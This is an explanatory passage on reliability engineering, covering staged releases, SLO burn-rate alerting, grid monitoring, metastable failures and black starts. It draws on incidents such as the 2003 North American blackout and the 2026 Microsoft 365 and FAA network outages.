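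DORA suggests that approval boards can increase the risk. When approval takes weeks, teams save up their changes and release them in large batches, which do more damage if they fail and make it harder to tell which change caused the trouble. People far from the work may also not understand its effects. DORA recommends review by a colleague on the same team, backed by automated tests and monitoring. Kosli quotes a finding by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates.

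Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. This is weaker evidence about safety than it seems, because DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) defines low performance as a combination of slow delivery and high instability, and an approval board slows delivery almost by definition. Organisations may also set up boards because they have had serious failures. The finding of no benefit from outside approval is therefore more informative, though it also comes from a survey and not an experiment.

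AI coding tools increase the number of changes that teams have to check. Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026) reports that in DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI use was associated with an estimated 7.2% fall in release stability and a 1.5% fall in the amount delivered. In the 2025 survey, which had nearly 5,000 respondents (Harvey and DeBellis, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, 2025), people who used AI more reported delivering more, but AI use was still linked to instability (RedMonk, 2025).

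Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he was not surprised, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second. The surveys cannot show that AI caused the instability, and today's coding tools are much more capable than those of 2025. Even if AI-written changes fail no more often than others, a team that makes twice as many changes will have twice as many failures to handle.

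AI more than doubled the number of changes Spotify's engineers merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company responded by reviewing its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks.

More changes also mean more overlap between releases. Cloudflare's system for running customers' programs went through more than 50 releases in one week in 2026, or about seven a day. If each took a full day to spread, about seven would be in progress at any time. When errors rise, engineers must work out which release to reverse. They can reduce the overlap by shortening the waiting periods, but they would miss more of the faults that take time to appear.

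### Changes that no one can reverse

Rollback restores an earlier version of a program or its settings, but it does not undo what the new version did while running. If a faulty program deletes customers' records, engineers need a backup to recover them, but a backup can't reverse a payment the program sent or make a document it published private again.

Data can also prevent a rollback. Suppose a new version stores addresses in a different format. After a day, thousands of records may be in the new format, which the old version cannot read. Engineers can avoid this by splitting the change into several releases. The first reads both formats but still writes the old one. They release a version that writes the new format only after the first is running everywhere. They remove support for the old format last, once they are confident they won't need to go back. This takes longer, but at each step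 the previous version still works.

A rollback also works only if operators can still reach the machines. CrowdStrike had a corrected file but could not deliver it to computers that crashed on starting. Network operators have the same problem when a change cuts the connection they would use to reverse it. And software cannot reverse physical mistakes. Google staff adding capacity once unplugged cables that were still carrying traffic, and none of the company's automatic checks could prevent it.

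### Urgent security fixes

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had good reason to have faster routes, because a canary that runs for a day leaves most customers exposed to attack for a day longer. If the software runs on customers' own machines, attackers can also use the delay to compare the old and new versions, find the flaw, and attack machines that are still waiting for the fix.

But a short test can still catch the worst faults. Suppose one urgent change in 200 would take down an entire network for an hour, and a ten-minute canary would catch it. Skipping the canary would then cause an average of 18 seconds of total outage per urgent change. The canary is worth running if leaving the network exposed for ten more minutes would do less harm than that, which is probably true for most fixes but might not be during a severe attack that is already under way.

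Cloudflare concluded that the ability to change its whole network within seconds is useful but rarely needed. DORA advises organisations to make their normal process fast enough for emergencies, so that people aren't tempted to bypass it. An urgent release can keep the canary and the automatic rollback and shorten only the waiting time. Even with a shorter wait, these safeguards would have caught the CrowdStrike rule and both of Cloudflare's changes, because all three caused failures soon after reaching live machines. They would still miss a fault that takes days to appear.

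## Monitoring a system from its outputs

A staged release protects users only if someone notices that the new version is doing harm. A large service has millions of parts, and some are always broken without affecting anyone, so operators mainly watch what users receive and, on a power grid, a few physical quantities such as frequency. These measurements respond to harm from many causes, including causes nobody has thought of. They rarely show where the fault is, so engineers still need readings from individual parts once they know that something is wrong.

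### Error budgets and burn rates

A *service-level objective* is a numerical target for what users experience. For example, a company might want 99.9% of requests to its website to succeed over 30 days. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so with steady traffic the site could fail completely for 43.2 minutes, or fail one request in 100 for three days, and still meet the target. Engineers call this allowance the *error budget*. Many teams release new features while some of the budget remains and work on reliability when it runs out.

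Choosing a good rule for when to wake an engineer is surprisingly hard. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* starts with the obvious one, an alarm whenever at least 0.1% of requests in the last ten minutes have failed. This alarm could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its target. Waiting for errors to persist can miss serious failures. If the site failed completely for five minutes out of every ten, a rule that required ten bad minutes in a row would never sound the alarm, although each outage would use up almost 12% of the failures the target allows in a month.

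Google recommends basing alarms on the *burn rate*, the speed at which errors use up the budget. At a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three days. A total outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes. As a starting point, Google suggests calling an engineer at once if the service has used 2% of its budget in an hour (a burn rate of 14.4) or 5% in six hours (a burn rate of 6). If the service has used 10% in three days, someone can look into the problem on the next working day.

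A total outage would set off the one-hour alarm after about 52 seconds, while a low, steady rate of errors would take hours or days to alert anyone. Google also requires a high burn rate over the last five minutes, so that the alarm stops soon after the errors do.

These rules need plenty of traffic. On a service with ten requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget and would wake someone. Engineers can add artificial requests, but their successes hide faults that affect only real users. Very strict targets are also a problem, because a target of 99.999% allows 26 seconds of total failure a month, and many monitoring systems take longer than that to collect their readings.

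An overall percentage can also hide a complete failure for a few people. If one customer sends one in every 2,000 requests and all of that customer's requests fail, the site's success rate can still be 99.95%. Google's thresholds come from its engineers' experience, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of outages with and without such alarms would be.

### Watching the internet and the grid

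No company can see how the whole internet is routing traffic, so network operators share their routes through public *route collectors*. The best known belong to RouteViews, a University of Oregon project, and to the Routing Information Service (RIS) of RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East. Routers in hundreds of networks send their routes to these collectors, which record them but carry no traffic. The holder of a prefix (a block of IP addresses) can then set an alarm for any route that originates from an unexpected network or covers only part of the prefix.

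The collectors miss false routes that never reach a participating network. Because they record routes rather than the paths packets take, they can also miss the stealthy hijacks that Chen and colleagues found. Some unfamiliar origins are legitimate, such as when a company asks a protection service to announce its addresses during an attack. An operator needs to know about such arrangements to tell them from a hijack.

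Grid operators can tell whether generation matches consumption across a whole synchronous area by measuring its frequency, which anyone can do at a wall socket. But an overloaded line or a high local voltage may barely affect the frequency. To find those problems, operators have to estimate the flows and voltages throughout the network from meters that cover only part of it and are sometimes wrong.

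*State estimation* combines the readings with a model of how the equipment connects. Suppose meters show 300 MW entering a junction on one line and 180 MW and 140 MW leaving on two others. Since a junction can't store power, at least one reading is wrong. If the meters are equally reliable, the best estimate changes each reading by 6.7 MW, giving 306.7 in and 173.3 and 133.3 out. If one of the outgoing lines had no meter, the software would calculate its flow from the other two readings.

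On a real grid, the software finds the set of voltages that best fits all the readings. It usually minimises the sum of the squared differences between measured and calculated values, giving more weight to the more reliable meters. A large remaining difference suggests a faulty meter or a mistake in the model, such as a line shown as connected when it is not.

Operators also need readings often enough to catch fast changes. Grid companies in North America exchanged readings every two to four seconds in 2003, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). That is too slow for some oscillations. In one before the Iberian blackout, power swung back and forth once every 1.6 seconds (0.63 hertz), according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Operators need at least two readings per swing to detect an oscillation, and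 many more to follow it well.

*Phasor measurement units* typically report 25 or 50 times a second on a 50-hertz grid and 30 or 60 times a second on a 60-hertz one. Each report gives the size of the voltage and its angle, which is how far the alternating voltage is through its cycle. Satellite clocks give every reading an accurate timestamp, so operators can compare angles hundreds of kilometres apart and see parts of the grid swinging against each other.

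### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of about 50 million people across eight US states and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy didn't know that its alarms had stopped working. A task force set up by the US and Canadian governments to investigate concluded that the blackout had been preventable.

Two organisations should have noticed the danger. FirstEnergy's control room ran the company's lines, and the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) monitored the wider region as its coordinator. At about 12:15 MISO's state estimator began giving poor results because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst turned off the setting that ran the software every five minutes so that he could work on the problem. He had corrected the model by 13:07, but he forgot to turn the setting back on before going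 to lunch.

MISO's staff discovered this at about 14:40, but by then the model was wrong again. The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had hit a tree and disconnected at 14:02, and MISO's software did not receive the line's status automatically. When an engineer suspected this line, a MISO operator mistakenly said it was in service. The staff got a good result at 15:41 and had the software running normally by 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began. The line's loss had almost no effect on FirstEnergy's grid and mattered only because it stopped the state estimator from working.

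FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14 and stopped alerting the company's operators to changes. Nothing warned them that the alarms had stopped. The rest of the control system mostly kept collecting correct readings and sending them to neighbouring companies. At 14:41 the computer running the alarm program failed, and the system moved the stalled program to a backup. The fault moved with it, and the backup failed 13 minutes later in another common-mode failure.

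The failures automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main computer by 15:08. Their checks showed that all the programs were running, so they thought they had solved the problem. But the alarm program was still frozen, and they did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. Meanwhile, some paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, with the pens stuck at the last valid reading.

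Between 15:05 and 15:41 FirstEnergy lost three major lines to overgrown trees. All three were carrying less than their emergency limits, but each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

| Line | Time of loss | Load as a share of emergency limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 15:05 | 44% |
| Hanna–Juniper | 15:32 | 88% |
| Star–South Canton | 15:41 | 93% |
| Sammis–Star | 16:05:57 | about 120% |

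After the first line was lost, the grid no longer met the N-1 rule, and FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to correct this. Its operators did not know the line was out of service, and they had not run a contingency analysis even though a large generator at Eastlake had failed at 13:31.

The neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), called FirstEnergy's control room at 14:32 to ask about a brief disconnection of the Star–South Canton line, which the two companies shared. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19, after its own equipment had confirmed the disconnection, and got a similar response. AEP's staff then decided to treat their reading as a fluke, although it was correct.

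From 15:35 the calls became more urgent. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes and warned twice that the plant might not stay connected. A tree-trimming crew saw a line hit a tree but named the wrong line. The operator could see power flowing on the line they named, so the report added to the confusion. At 15:42 an operator finally told the computer staff that "we've got something seriously sick". When PJM called about a dangerous overload at 15:56, FirstEnergy's staff still thought the trouble was elsewhere and that "AEP must have lost some major stuff".

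NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) partly blamed the operators for not noticing that no alarms had arrived after 14:14. The Task Force also found that operators had rarely shared what callers told them. They sat in separate rooms and kept separate handwritten logs. They had no large map showing which lines were in service, and little training for emergencies.

From 15:39, smaller lines around Akron and Cleveland began to overload, sag and disconnect. At 16:05:57, relays disconnected the Sammis–Star line because its high current and low voltage resembled a short circuit. More major lines in Ohio disconnected about three minutes later. At 16:10:36 lines in Michigan began to disconnect, and nine seconds later the north-east separated from the rest of the eastern grid. By 16:12 it had broken into several islands. The blackout cut off 61,800 MW of demand, and some places had no power for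 four days. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The Task Force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, before the Sammis–Star line failed would have prevented the wider blackout. The company had no automatic system for this, so its operators would have had to recognise the emergency and deliberately black out part of a large urban area. Working alarms would have given them about an hour to do it, but they had so little emergency training that they might still have hesitated.

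### Measurement gaps in Spain

On the morning of the 2025 Iberian blackout, the operators' calculations showed that the grid met the N-1 rule, which requires it to withstand the loss of any single component, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Those calculations gave little warning of a collapse through rising voltage. The operators also could not monitor some of the equipment involved.

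Neither the national operators nor the local distribution companies could monitor most solar installations below 1 MW. Investigators later estimated how much generation these installations had lost, partly from two solar equipment manufacturers' records. In the last minute before the first large disconnection, demand on the local grids appeared to rise by about 317 MW. Power Magazine reports that this was partly because rooftop panels had disconnected, so their owners drew power from the grid instead.

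Investigators of the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal had more than 300 gigabytes of data, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*, but still could not fully reconstruct the event. According to passages of the final report quoted by WattClarity, many events happened very close together, and some clocks were not accurate enough to put them in order. The published sequence may also leave out some disconnections. Digital Substation reports that there were too few phasor measurement units to fully reconstruct the earlier oscillations. NREL's independent study, *April 28th 2025 Spanish Blackout Analysis*, lacked data from the units nearest the trouble because they were offline.

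Several Spanish generating and distribution companies supplied their data late, while companies in Portugal and France supplied theirs on time, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The expert panel recommended more phasor measurement units, a live view of small generators, and standard records that companies can deliver within 24 hours of a major event.

The final collapse was too fast for anyone to stop, but better displays could have shown operators earlier how little reactive power they had in reserve. The panel also recommended investigating every unexpected disconnection during normal operation. These investigations depend more on good records than on fast reactions, and they could reveal badly chosen protection settings before many plants disconnect at once.

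### Gray failure

FirstEnergy's neighbours could see a fault that its own control room could not. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) describe the same problem at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They define a *gray failure* as one in which the system appears unhealthy to at least one user but healthy to its own monitor. The user can be a person, a program or another system. Because the monitor detects no fault, it does not start a repair.

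In one case at Azure, a fault such as a driver bug cut some customers' virtual machines off from the network. Azure checked these machines through *heartbeats*, regular signals that each machine was running. The heartbeats went through the host computer instead of the broken connection, so the monitor kept marking the machines as healthy until customers complained.

In another case, automatic repairs made things worse. A storage server was running out of space, but a bug hid this from the software that decided where to put new data. The software kept sending data to the server, which crashed, restarted and crashed again. Azure eventually took the server out of service, which put more load on the others until they failed in the same way. The designers had assumed that a server either works or has stopped, and that a restart can fix a stopped one.

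Spare equipment can also make a gray failure more likely to affect users. Large data centres have several central switches, and traffic automatically avoids one that stops working, but usually not one that silently loses a few packets. Suppose a request needs answers from *m* servers, and each message crosses one of *n* central switches at random. The chance that the request uses a particular switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. With 16 switches and 100 servers, this is 99.8%, so one faulty switch can delay almost every request. Adding switches makes it more likely that at least one has such a fault.

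Huang and colleagues recommend measuring several signs of health and testing the system in ways that resemble real use, for example by having servers regularly message one another. Combining reports from many machines can also reveal a switch that loses too few packets for any single machine to identify. They accept that monitoring will still miss some problems that customers experience, because a cloud provider cannot reproduce every customer's use of its service, and too much testing can overload a system that is already struggling.

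*Gray Failure* (2017) attributes most cloud incidents to gray failures, a judgement based on running Azure, without a published count. Li and Huang made a similar claim about major breakdowns in a 2024 talk.

### False alarms and overloaded control rooms

More checks can reduce the number of missed faults, but they also produce more false alarms. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 10,000 checks, and the checks detect 99% of faults but also raise an alarm in 1% of the cases without one. A million checks would then detect 99 of 100 faults and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of the alarms would be real.

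Improving detection to 100% would add only one real alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half of the alarms real. Engineers could get a similar result by requiring two tests that make unrelated mistakes to agree, but would then miss two faults in 100 instead of one. The same arithmetic applies to an AI company that checks millions of conversations for rare kinds of misuse.

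Anyone who finds that 99 alarms in 100 are false will start to ignore them all, including the real one. Even real alarms can be useless if too many arrive together. More than 100 went off in the first minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, and operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. In the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

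MISO had a similar problem in 2003. At around 15:00 its contingency software, which was unreliable that afternoon, listed several hundred violations. MISO also received an alarm when FirstEnergy's first line disconnected, but the alarm identified only the circuit breakers, so an operator would have had to look up which line they were on. MISO did not discover the loss of the line until that evening.

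These cases come from accident investigations, so they do not show how many control rooms cope with just as many alarms. The cases still suggest that each alarm should identify a problem that someone needs to act on. EEMUA 191, a widely used industrial guideline, treats about one alarm every ten minutes as a manageable long-term average for one operator. Operators also need a regular test signal so that they can tell a quiet grid from a broken alarm system, which FirstEnergy's staff could not do.

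### AI tools for diagnosing faults

After an alarm goes off, engineers have to find the cause, and several companies now sell AI tools that search logs and measurements for it. Surfing Complexity's *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* judges that most companies are still evaluating these tools, whereas AI coding tools are already widely used.

In early tests, language models rarely identified the cause of a failure from a system's records. In *OpenRCA* (2025), Xu and colleagues gave them 335 failures from three business software systems, with 68 gigabytes of logs and other records. The best model, Claude 3.5, identified the cause in 11.34% of cases, even with a program designed to help it search. Models have improved greatly since then, so this result is a poor guide to what today's tools can do, but it does show that a tool can have all the records and still miss the cause.

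A wrong diagnosis does less harm if engineers can test it easily, for example by reversing the change that the tool flagged, and more if it stops them from looking for other causes. Surfing Complexity warns that AI tools, like people, tend to fixate on one explanation. FirstEnergy's operators, for example, blamed a neighbouring utility, and Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack in November 2025. The blog recommends having several people or AI agents pursue different explanations.

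Someone then has to track who is testing which idea and whether users are still affected. According to Surfing Complexity, the tools on sale can summarise an incident when asked, but none appears to do this coordination. FirstEnergy also lacked it, and the clues, many of them supplied by callers, were spread among different operators.

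## Stopping failures from spreading and restarting afterwards

When something breaks, software usually starts trying to recover before any engineer knows. Apps repeat failed requests, traffic moves from broken servers to working ones, and crashed programs restart. These responses fix many small failures without anyone noticing. During an overload, though, they add work to a system that already has too much, and can keep the system down long after the original fault is gone.

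### Failures that outlast their causes

In a *metastable failure*, a trigger such as a short network fault pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there. The service can therefore stay broken even after engineers find and remove the trigger. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes this pattern, drawing on cases at Facebook.

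Retries can create such a loop. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If customers' apps get no answer within two seconds, they try again, making up to three attempts in total. Then the server freezes for ten seconds. Four seconds into the freeze, first, second and third attempts are arriving together, at 2,100 requests a second. By the end of the freeze, about 16,800 requests are waiting.

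The server then runs at full speed again, handling requests in the order they arrived. Each one has waited more than two seconds, so the app that sent it has given up and ignores the answer. Requests keep arriving at 2,100 a second and the server handles only 1,000, so the queue grows by 1,100 a second and no customer gets an answer in time.

While every attempt is failing, the queue shrinks only if three times the first-time demand is less than 1,000 requests a second. That limits first-time demand to about 333 requests a second, less than half of what the server handled comfortably before the freeze. If engineers blocked enough customers to bring it down to 200, the server would be answering on time again within a minute, and they could gradually let the others back in.

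The figure of 333 is for the worst case, in which all the server's work is wasted. If the server could keep giving 1,000 timely answers a second, it would serve the 700 new customers who arrive each second and also clear the backlog. The loop therefore depends on both wasted work and retries, so engineers can try to stop it by reducing either one.

Bronson and colleagues call a system vulnerable when it is running well but a large enough trigger would tip it into the loop. The server in the example is vulnerable at any load above 333. Operators often accept this vulnerability because staying below that level would leave two-thirds of the server's capacity idle.

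Other loops reduce capacity. Many websites keep recent answers in a *cache*, a fast store, so the database doesn't have to look them up again. If the cache normally handles 90% of requests and someone empties it, the database receives ten times its usual load. The database may then answer too slowly to refill the cache, so the load stays high.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Lexiang Huang and colleagues, 2022) identifies 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations from public incident reports, including at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business over a decade. Retries helped to sustain more than half of the 22. Engineers' mistakes triggered about 45%, and bursts of load about 35%. Companies tend to publish reports on their worst outages, so the study shows that these failures recur in serious incidents but not how common they are overall.

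A more recent outage at the same company appears to fit. On 20 October 2025, a latent defect at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, stopped customers and other AWS services from connecting to its DynamoDB database service. The defect was in the software that manages the database's network addresses. The connection errors ended at 2:40 a.m., but attempts to launch new virtual servers kept failing until 10:36, partly because the software that manages the physical machines had lost contact with many of them. It had so many to re-register that attempts expired and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually cleared the backlog by limiting new work and restarting parts of the software.

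Adding servers does not always help either. Latitude, a small company whose gateway passes customers' requests to AI providers, had a surge of traffic in May 2025. Its software immediately started more servers, but they all shared one outbound connection, and the extra traffic used up that connection's capacity. Latitude's *May 30th, 2025* (2025) reports that all traffic through the gateway failed for two hours and 22 minutes.

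### Limiting retries and refusing work

The easiest defence to add is a retry budget, which limits how many retries apps can send. If retries can add no more than 10% to normal traffic, the server in the example never receives more than 770 requests a second. A ten-second freeze then leaves at most 7,700 requests waiting, and the server is answering on time again about 25 seconds later.

Retry limits matter even more when programs call other programs. Suppose a web page calls a shopping service, which calls a payment service, which calls a database. If each of the three callers makes up to three attempts, one click can produce 27 requests to the database. Engineers can avoid this by allowing retries at only one level.

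Many programs also wait longer before each retry and add a random delay, so customers who lost their connection at the same moment don't all return together. This works well after a brief fault, but in a long overload it mostly postpones the retries, and the average load hardly changes because new customers keep arriving.

A server can also refuse requests that it has no time to answer, much as a grid disconnects some customers to keep the rest supplied. If refusing a request takes a twentieth as much work as answering it, a server facing 2,100 requests a second can still answer about 940 of them on time. That is more than the 700 new customers a second, so the backlog clears without help. The server has to refuse early, because if it checks a password and looks up an account first, it may spend most of its capacity on requests it then refuses.

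A *circuit breaker* is software in the calling program that stops excess calls at their source. It counts recent failures and blocks further calls when there are too many. For example, it might block calls for 30 seconds after more than half of the last 100 have failed, then let a few through as a test and resume normal traffic if they succeed. This gives the failing service time to recover. But a badly placed breaker can make a failure worse. If a database is spread over ten machines and one fails, a breaker that watches the whole database and trips at 10% errors will also block the 90% of calls that would have worked.

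### Separate cells

Engineers can also divide a shared system into *cells*, complete copies that each have their own servers and data and serve some of the customers. With ten equal cells, an overload or a harmful request in one should affect only a tenth of the customers.

Engineers can reduce the damage further by giving customers different combinations of servers, a technique called *shuffle sharding*. Suppose a service has eight servers, and one customer's requests crash any server that handles them. If the servers form four fixed pairs, a quarter of the customers lose service. If each customer instead gets one of the 28 possible pairs at random, only about one customer in 28 loses both servers. Another 12 in 28 lose one server and can carry on with the other if it has enough spare capacity.

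Cells cost more because each needs its own spare capacity and cannot simply borrow from the others. They also stop protecting anyone if engineers install a faulty update in all of them at once, or if the part that directs customers to their cells fails. Connecting cells so that traffic can move from a failing cell to healthy ones spreads the failure if the traffic itself caused it. The temptation to connect them is still strong, and doing so does work when the cause is a dead machine.

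### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12–13 November 2026

Connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, pass through a large group of gateway servers. In July 2026 Microsoft installed a Windows fix made for these servers. The fix ran without trouble for more than three months, but it contained a defect that appeared only under heavy load.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) names three conditions that together exposed the defect on 12 November. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams, the chat and meeting service, had moved onto the Exchange gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. The gateways could normally have handled all three at once.

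The defect involved locks, which let only one processor core at a time change a piece of shared data while other cores that need it wait. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive quoted in Kelly's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), explained that this waiting had stopped the machines from responding. The problem was worst on newer servers with many cores. Testing missed it because the machines in the test lab had fewer cores and handled a different mix of traffic, according to Microsoft's preliminary report, reproduced in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Even a careful staged release in July would probably have revealed no problem, since the load needed to trigger the defect did not occur until November.

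Nearly 14% of capacity was out of service, so each remaining server was carrying about 16% more than usual before the Teams traffic arrived. When some of them stopped responding, the system automatically moved their traffic to the others, which then stopped responding too. In under two hours Microsoft had lost more than 80% of the servers. If the remaining fifth had received all the normal traffic, each server would have received five times its usual share, even without retries. Barriers that should have kept the failure within one region did not work, and the preliminary report gave no reason.

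Recovery was slow for several reasons. Waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it restarted, as in a metastable failure. Microsoft's usual rollback tools did not help because the faulty change was months old. Engineers also could not send the traffic around the gateways, because there was too much of it. At 07:20 UTC on 13 November they began installing a version with the old code restored, and brought servers back in batches, first in Asia-Pacific and then in Europe.

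The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes (Redmond, 2026, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*). For a customer without service throughout, that is 33 times the monthly error budget of a service with a 99.9% target. Microsoft then spent another 12 hours monitoring the system and clearing delayed email (365Fanatic, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*). Business customers' queued email all arrived eventually. Some messages to personal mailboxes unused for 30 days expired (Slashdot, 2026, *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures*). The first notice to customers went out about 20 minutes after the widespread trouble began.

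Microsoft blamed the missing capacity on a separate fault the day before in its preliminary report, but on planned maintenance in its final report. The later explanation weakens the case for linking this outage to the rush of security patches that US officials blamed for that month's failures.

### The air traffic network failure of 13 November 2026

The following afternoon, a flood of messages disrupted the network that connects US air traffic controllers to their radars and radios. L3Harris runs this network for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, the network became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft flying between airports, as Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy halted departures nationwide, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. A halt like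 this is a kind of load shedding, because it keeps aircraft on the ground while controllers handle those already in the air.

The FAA's early findings pointed to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris had been installing a new device. The network received roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Modern equipment should handle that easily, but parts of the FAA's network use technology from the 1980s. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites, so the flood of attempts probably depended on them. A metastable failure could have continued after they were blocked.

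On 30 November, L3Harris (2026) announced that two types of router were incompatible, despite "years of exhaustive technical analysis, testing and qualification". A recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit had made the problem worse. The company had taken immediate steps to prevent a repeat and asked the router's manufacturer, which it did not name, for a software change.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the new device's maker, Juniper, disputes the blame. It told Burke (2026), for *L3Harris Technologies*, that the device had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it. HPE also said the device was a converter that links old telephone-style circuits to modern networks, not a router, and that nobody had asked HPE for the software change. Cisco, which made the older routers, did not comment.

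L3Harris had installed 68 similar devices without trouble. Those 68 successes rule out only a failure rate above about 4%, and they provide little evidence about a fault that needs an unusual combination of equipment.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave the House aviation subcommittee a fuller explanation on 1 December. He blamed a bad installation and a bad configuration, but added that their effect had revealed a design flaw that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until three elements combined at once. *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Chappell, 2026) reports that the contractor set off the failure while trying to fix a network problem. PBS News' *WATCH LIVE* (2026) also attributes the halt to the bad installation of a new router.

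At a Senate hearing the next day, Duffy blamed L3Harris. His department had asked its inspector general to investigate the company, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). He also accepted that the department had to watch its contractors more closely, as AP's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) reports.

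The accounts conflict less than the dispute over blame suggests. An installer can make a mistake that matters only because two devices work badly together, and the resulting flood can spread only because nothing in the network stops it. Fixing the network's inability to stop the flood would be most useful, since the FAA still has about 1,500 copper lines to convert and cannot expect every installation to be perfect. A cap on connection attempts from each site, similar to the limits internet operators place on routes from neighbouring networks, might have confined the trouble to one or two places. For now, the FAA has switched off the function involved on more than 60 other Juniper devices and stopped installing new ones.

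### Facebook's lost tools, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. The company's head of infrastructure explained what happened in *More details about the October 4 outage* (Janardhan, 2021). During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command to check the capacity of the *backbone*, the private network that links Facebook's data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. A bug in the program that should have blocked such commands let it through.

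A safeguard then made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites around the world run the servers that translate names such as facebook.com into addresses. If one of these sites cannot reach the data centres, it withdraws its routes from the internet, on the assumption that its own connection is faulty, so that users go to a healthy site. With the backbone down, none of the sites could reach the data centres, so they all withdrew their routes, which was another common-mode failure. The translation servers were still running, but nobody could reach them.

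Engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network or the separate emergency one, and many of the internal tools for investigating the failure also depended on the missing address system. The company had to send people to the buildings. Getting in and making changes took time because Facebook had designed its sites to be hard to enter and its equipment to be hard to alter, even with physical access. Janardhan argued that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

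Outside Facebook, apps and people kept trying to connect. Cloudflare, which runs a public address-translation service, reported that such services were handling 30 times as many queries as usual. The extra load risked slowing down other websites.

Once the backbone was working, engineers brought services back gradually, as they had practised. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring everything at once could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded the caches.

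### Restarting a grid from nothing

Power engineers face a similar problem after a total blackout, because most large power stations need electricity to start. A coal station, for example, has to run pumps, fans and fuel mills before it can generate anything. If a neighbouring grid is still working, operators can import power from it, as Spain did from France and Morocco in April 2025. Otherwise they need a *black start*, in which they rebuild the grid from a few generators that can start without outside power. These are often hydroelectric stations, which need little more than a battery to open the gates, or gas turbines started by a diesel engine.

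Operators first start one of these units and connect it to a dead line leading to a larger station, which uses the power to start its own equipment. They then alternate between adding generators and reconnecting customers, because a generator needs some load to run steadily. Operators commonly limit each new block of customers to about 5% of the capacity running at the time. With 400 MW running, they would add no more than 20 MW at once, since a larger jump could slow the generators enough to trip their protection.

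Operators have difficulty estimating how much power a block will draw. After several hours without power, refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners all switch on together, so an area that normally uses 20 MW may briefly draw twice as much. Voltage is also hard to control while the lines carry little power. Several regions usually restart separately. Before joining two of them, operators have to match their frequency, voltage and the timing of their cycles, or the surge between them could shut both down again.

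Black-start generators are rarely used in that role, so defects can stay hidden. When a storm blacked out South Australia on 28 September 2016, both of the black-start sources the market operator had under contract failed. At one, a circuit breaker tripped when staff tried to start the main generator. The station had passed its test using a different switching sequence. At the other, the diesel generator meant to start the turbine broke down within seconds. Operators restored the state with power from neighbouring Victoria.

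In February 2021, extreme cold brought the Texas grid within minutes of total collapse. According to the federal inquiry, about four in five of its 28 black-start units had an outage, a reduction in output or a failed start at some point during the cold spell. The cold that can cause a blackout can also freeze the equipment or cut off the gas needed to restart the grid, and a test in mild weather would not reveal this weakness.

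American rules require a test at least once every three years that each black-start unit can start and energise a dead section of the grid. Some companies go further and use the unit to start the next power station on the route. In a 2018 review by federal regulators and NERC, companies that had done this said they learned things that led them to improve their restoration plans. Such tests are expensive and may require operators to take lines out of normal service, and no country can switch off its whole grid to practise.

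### Breaking things on purpose

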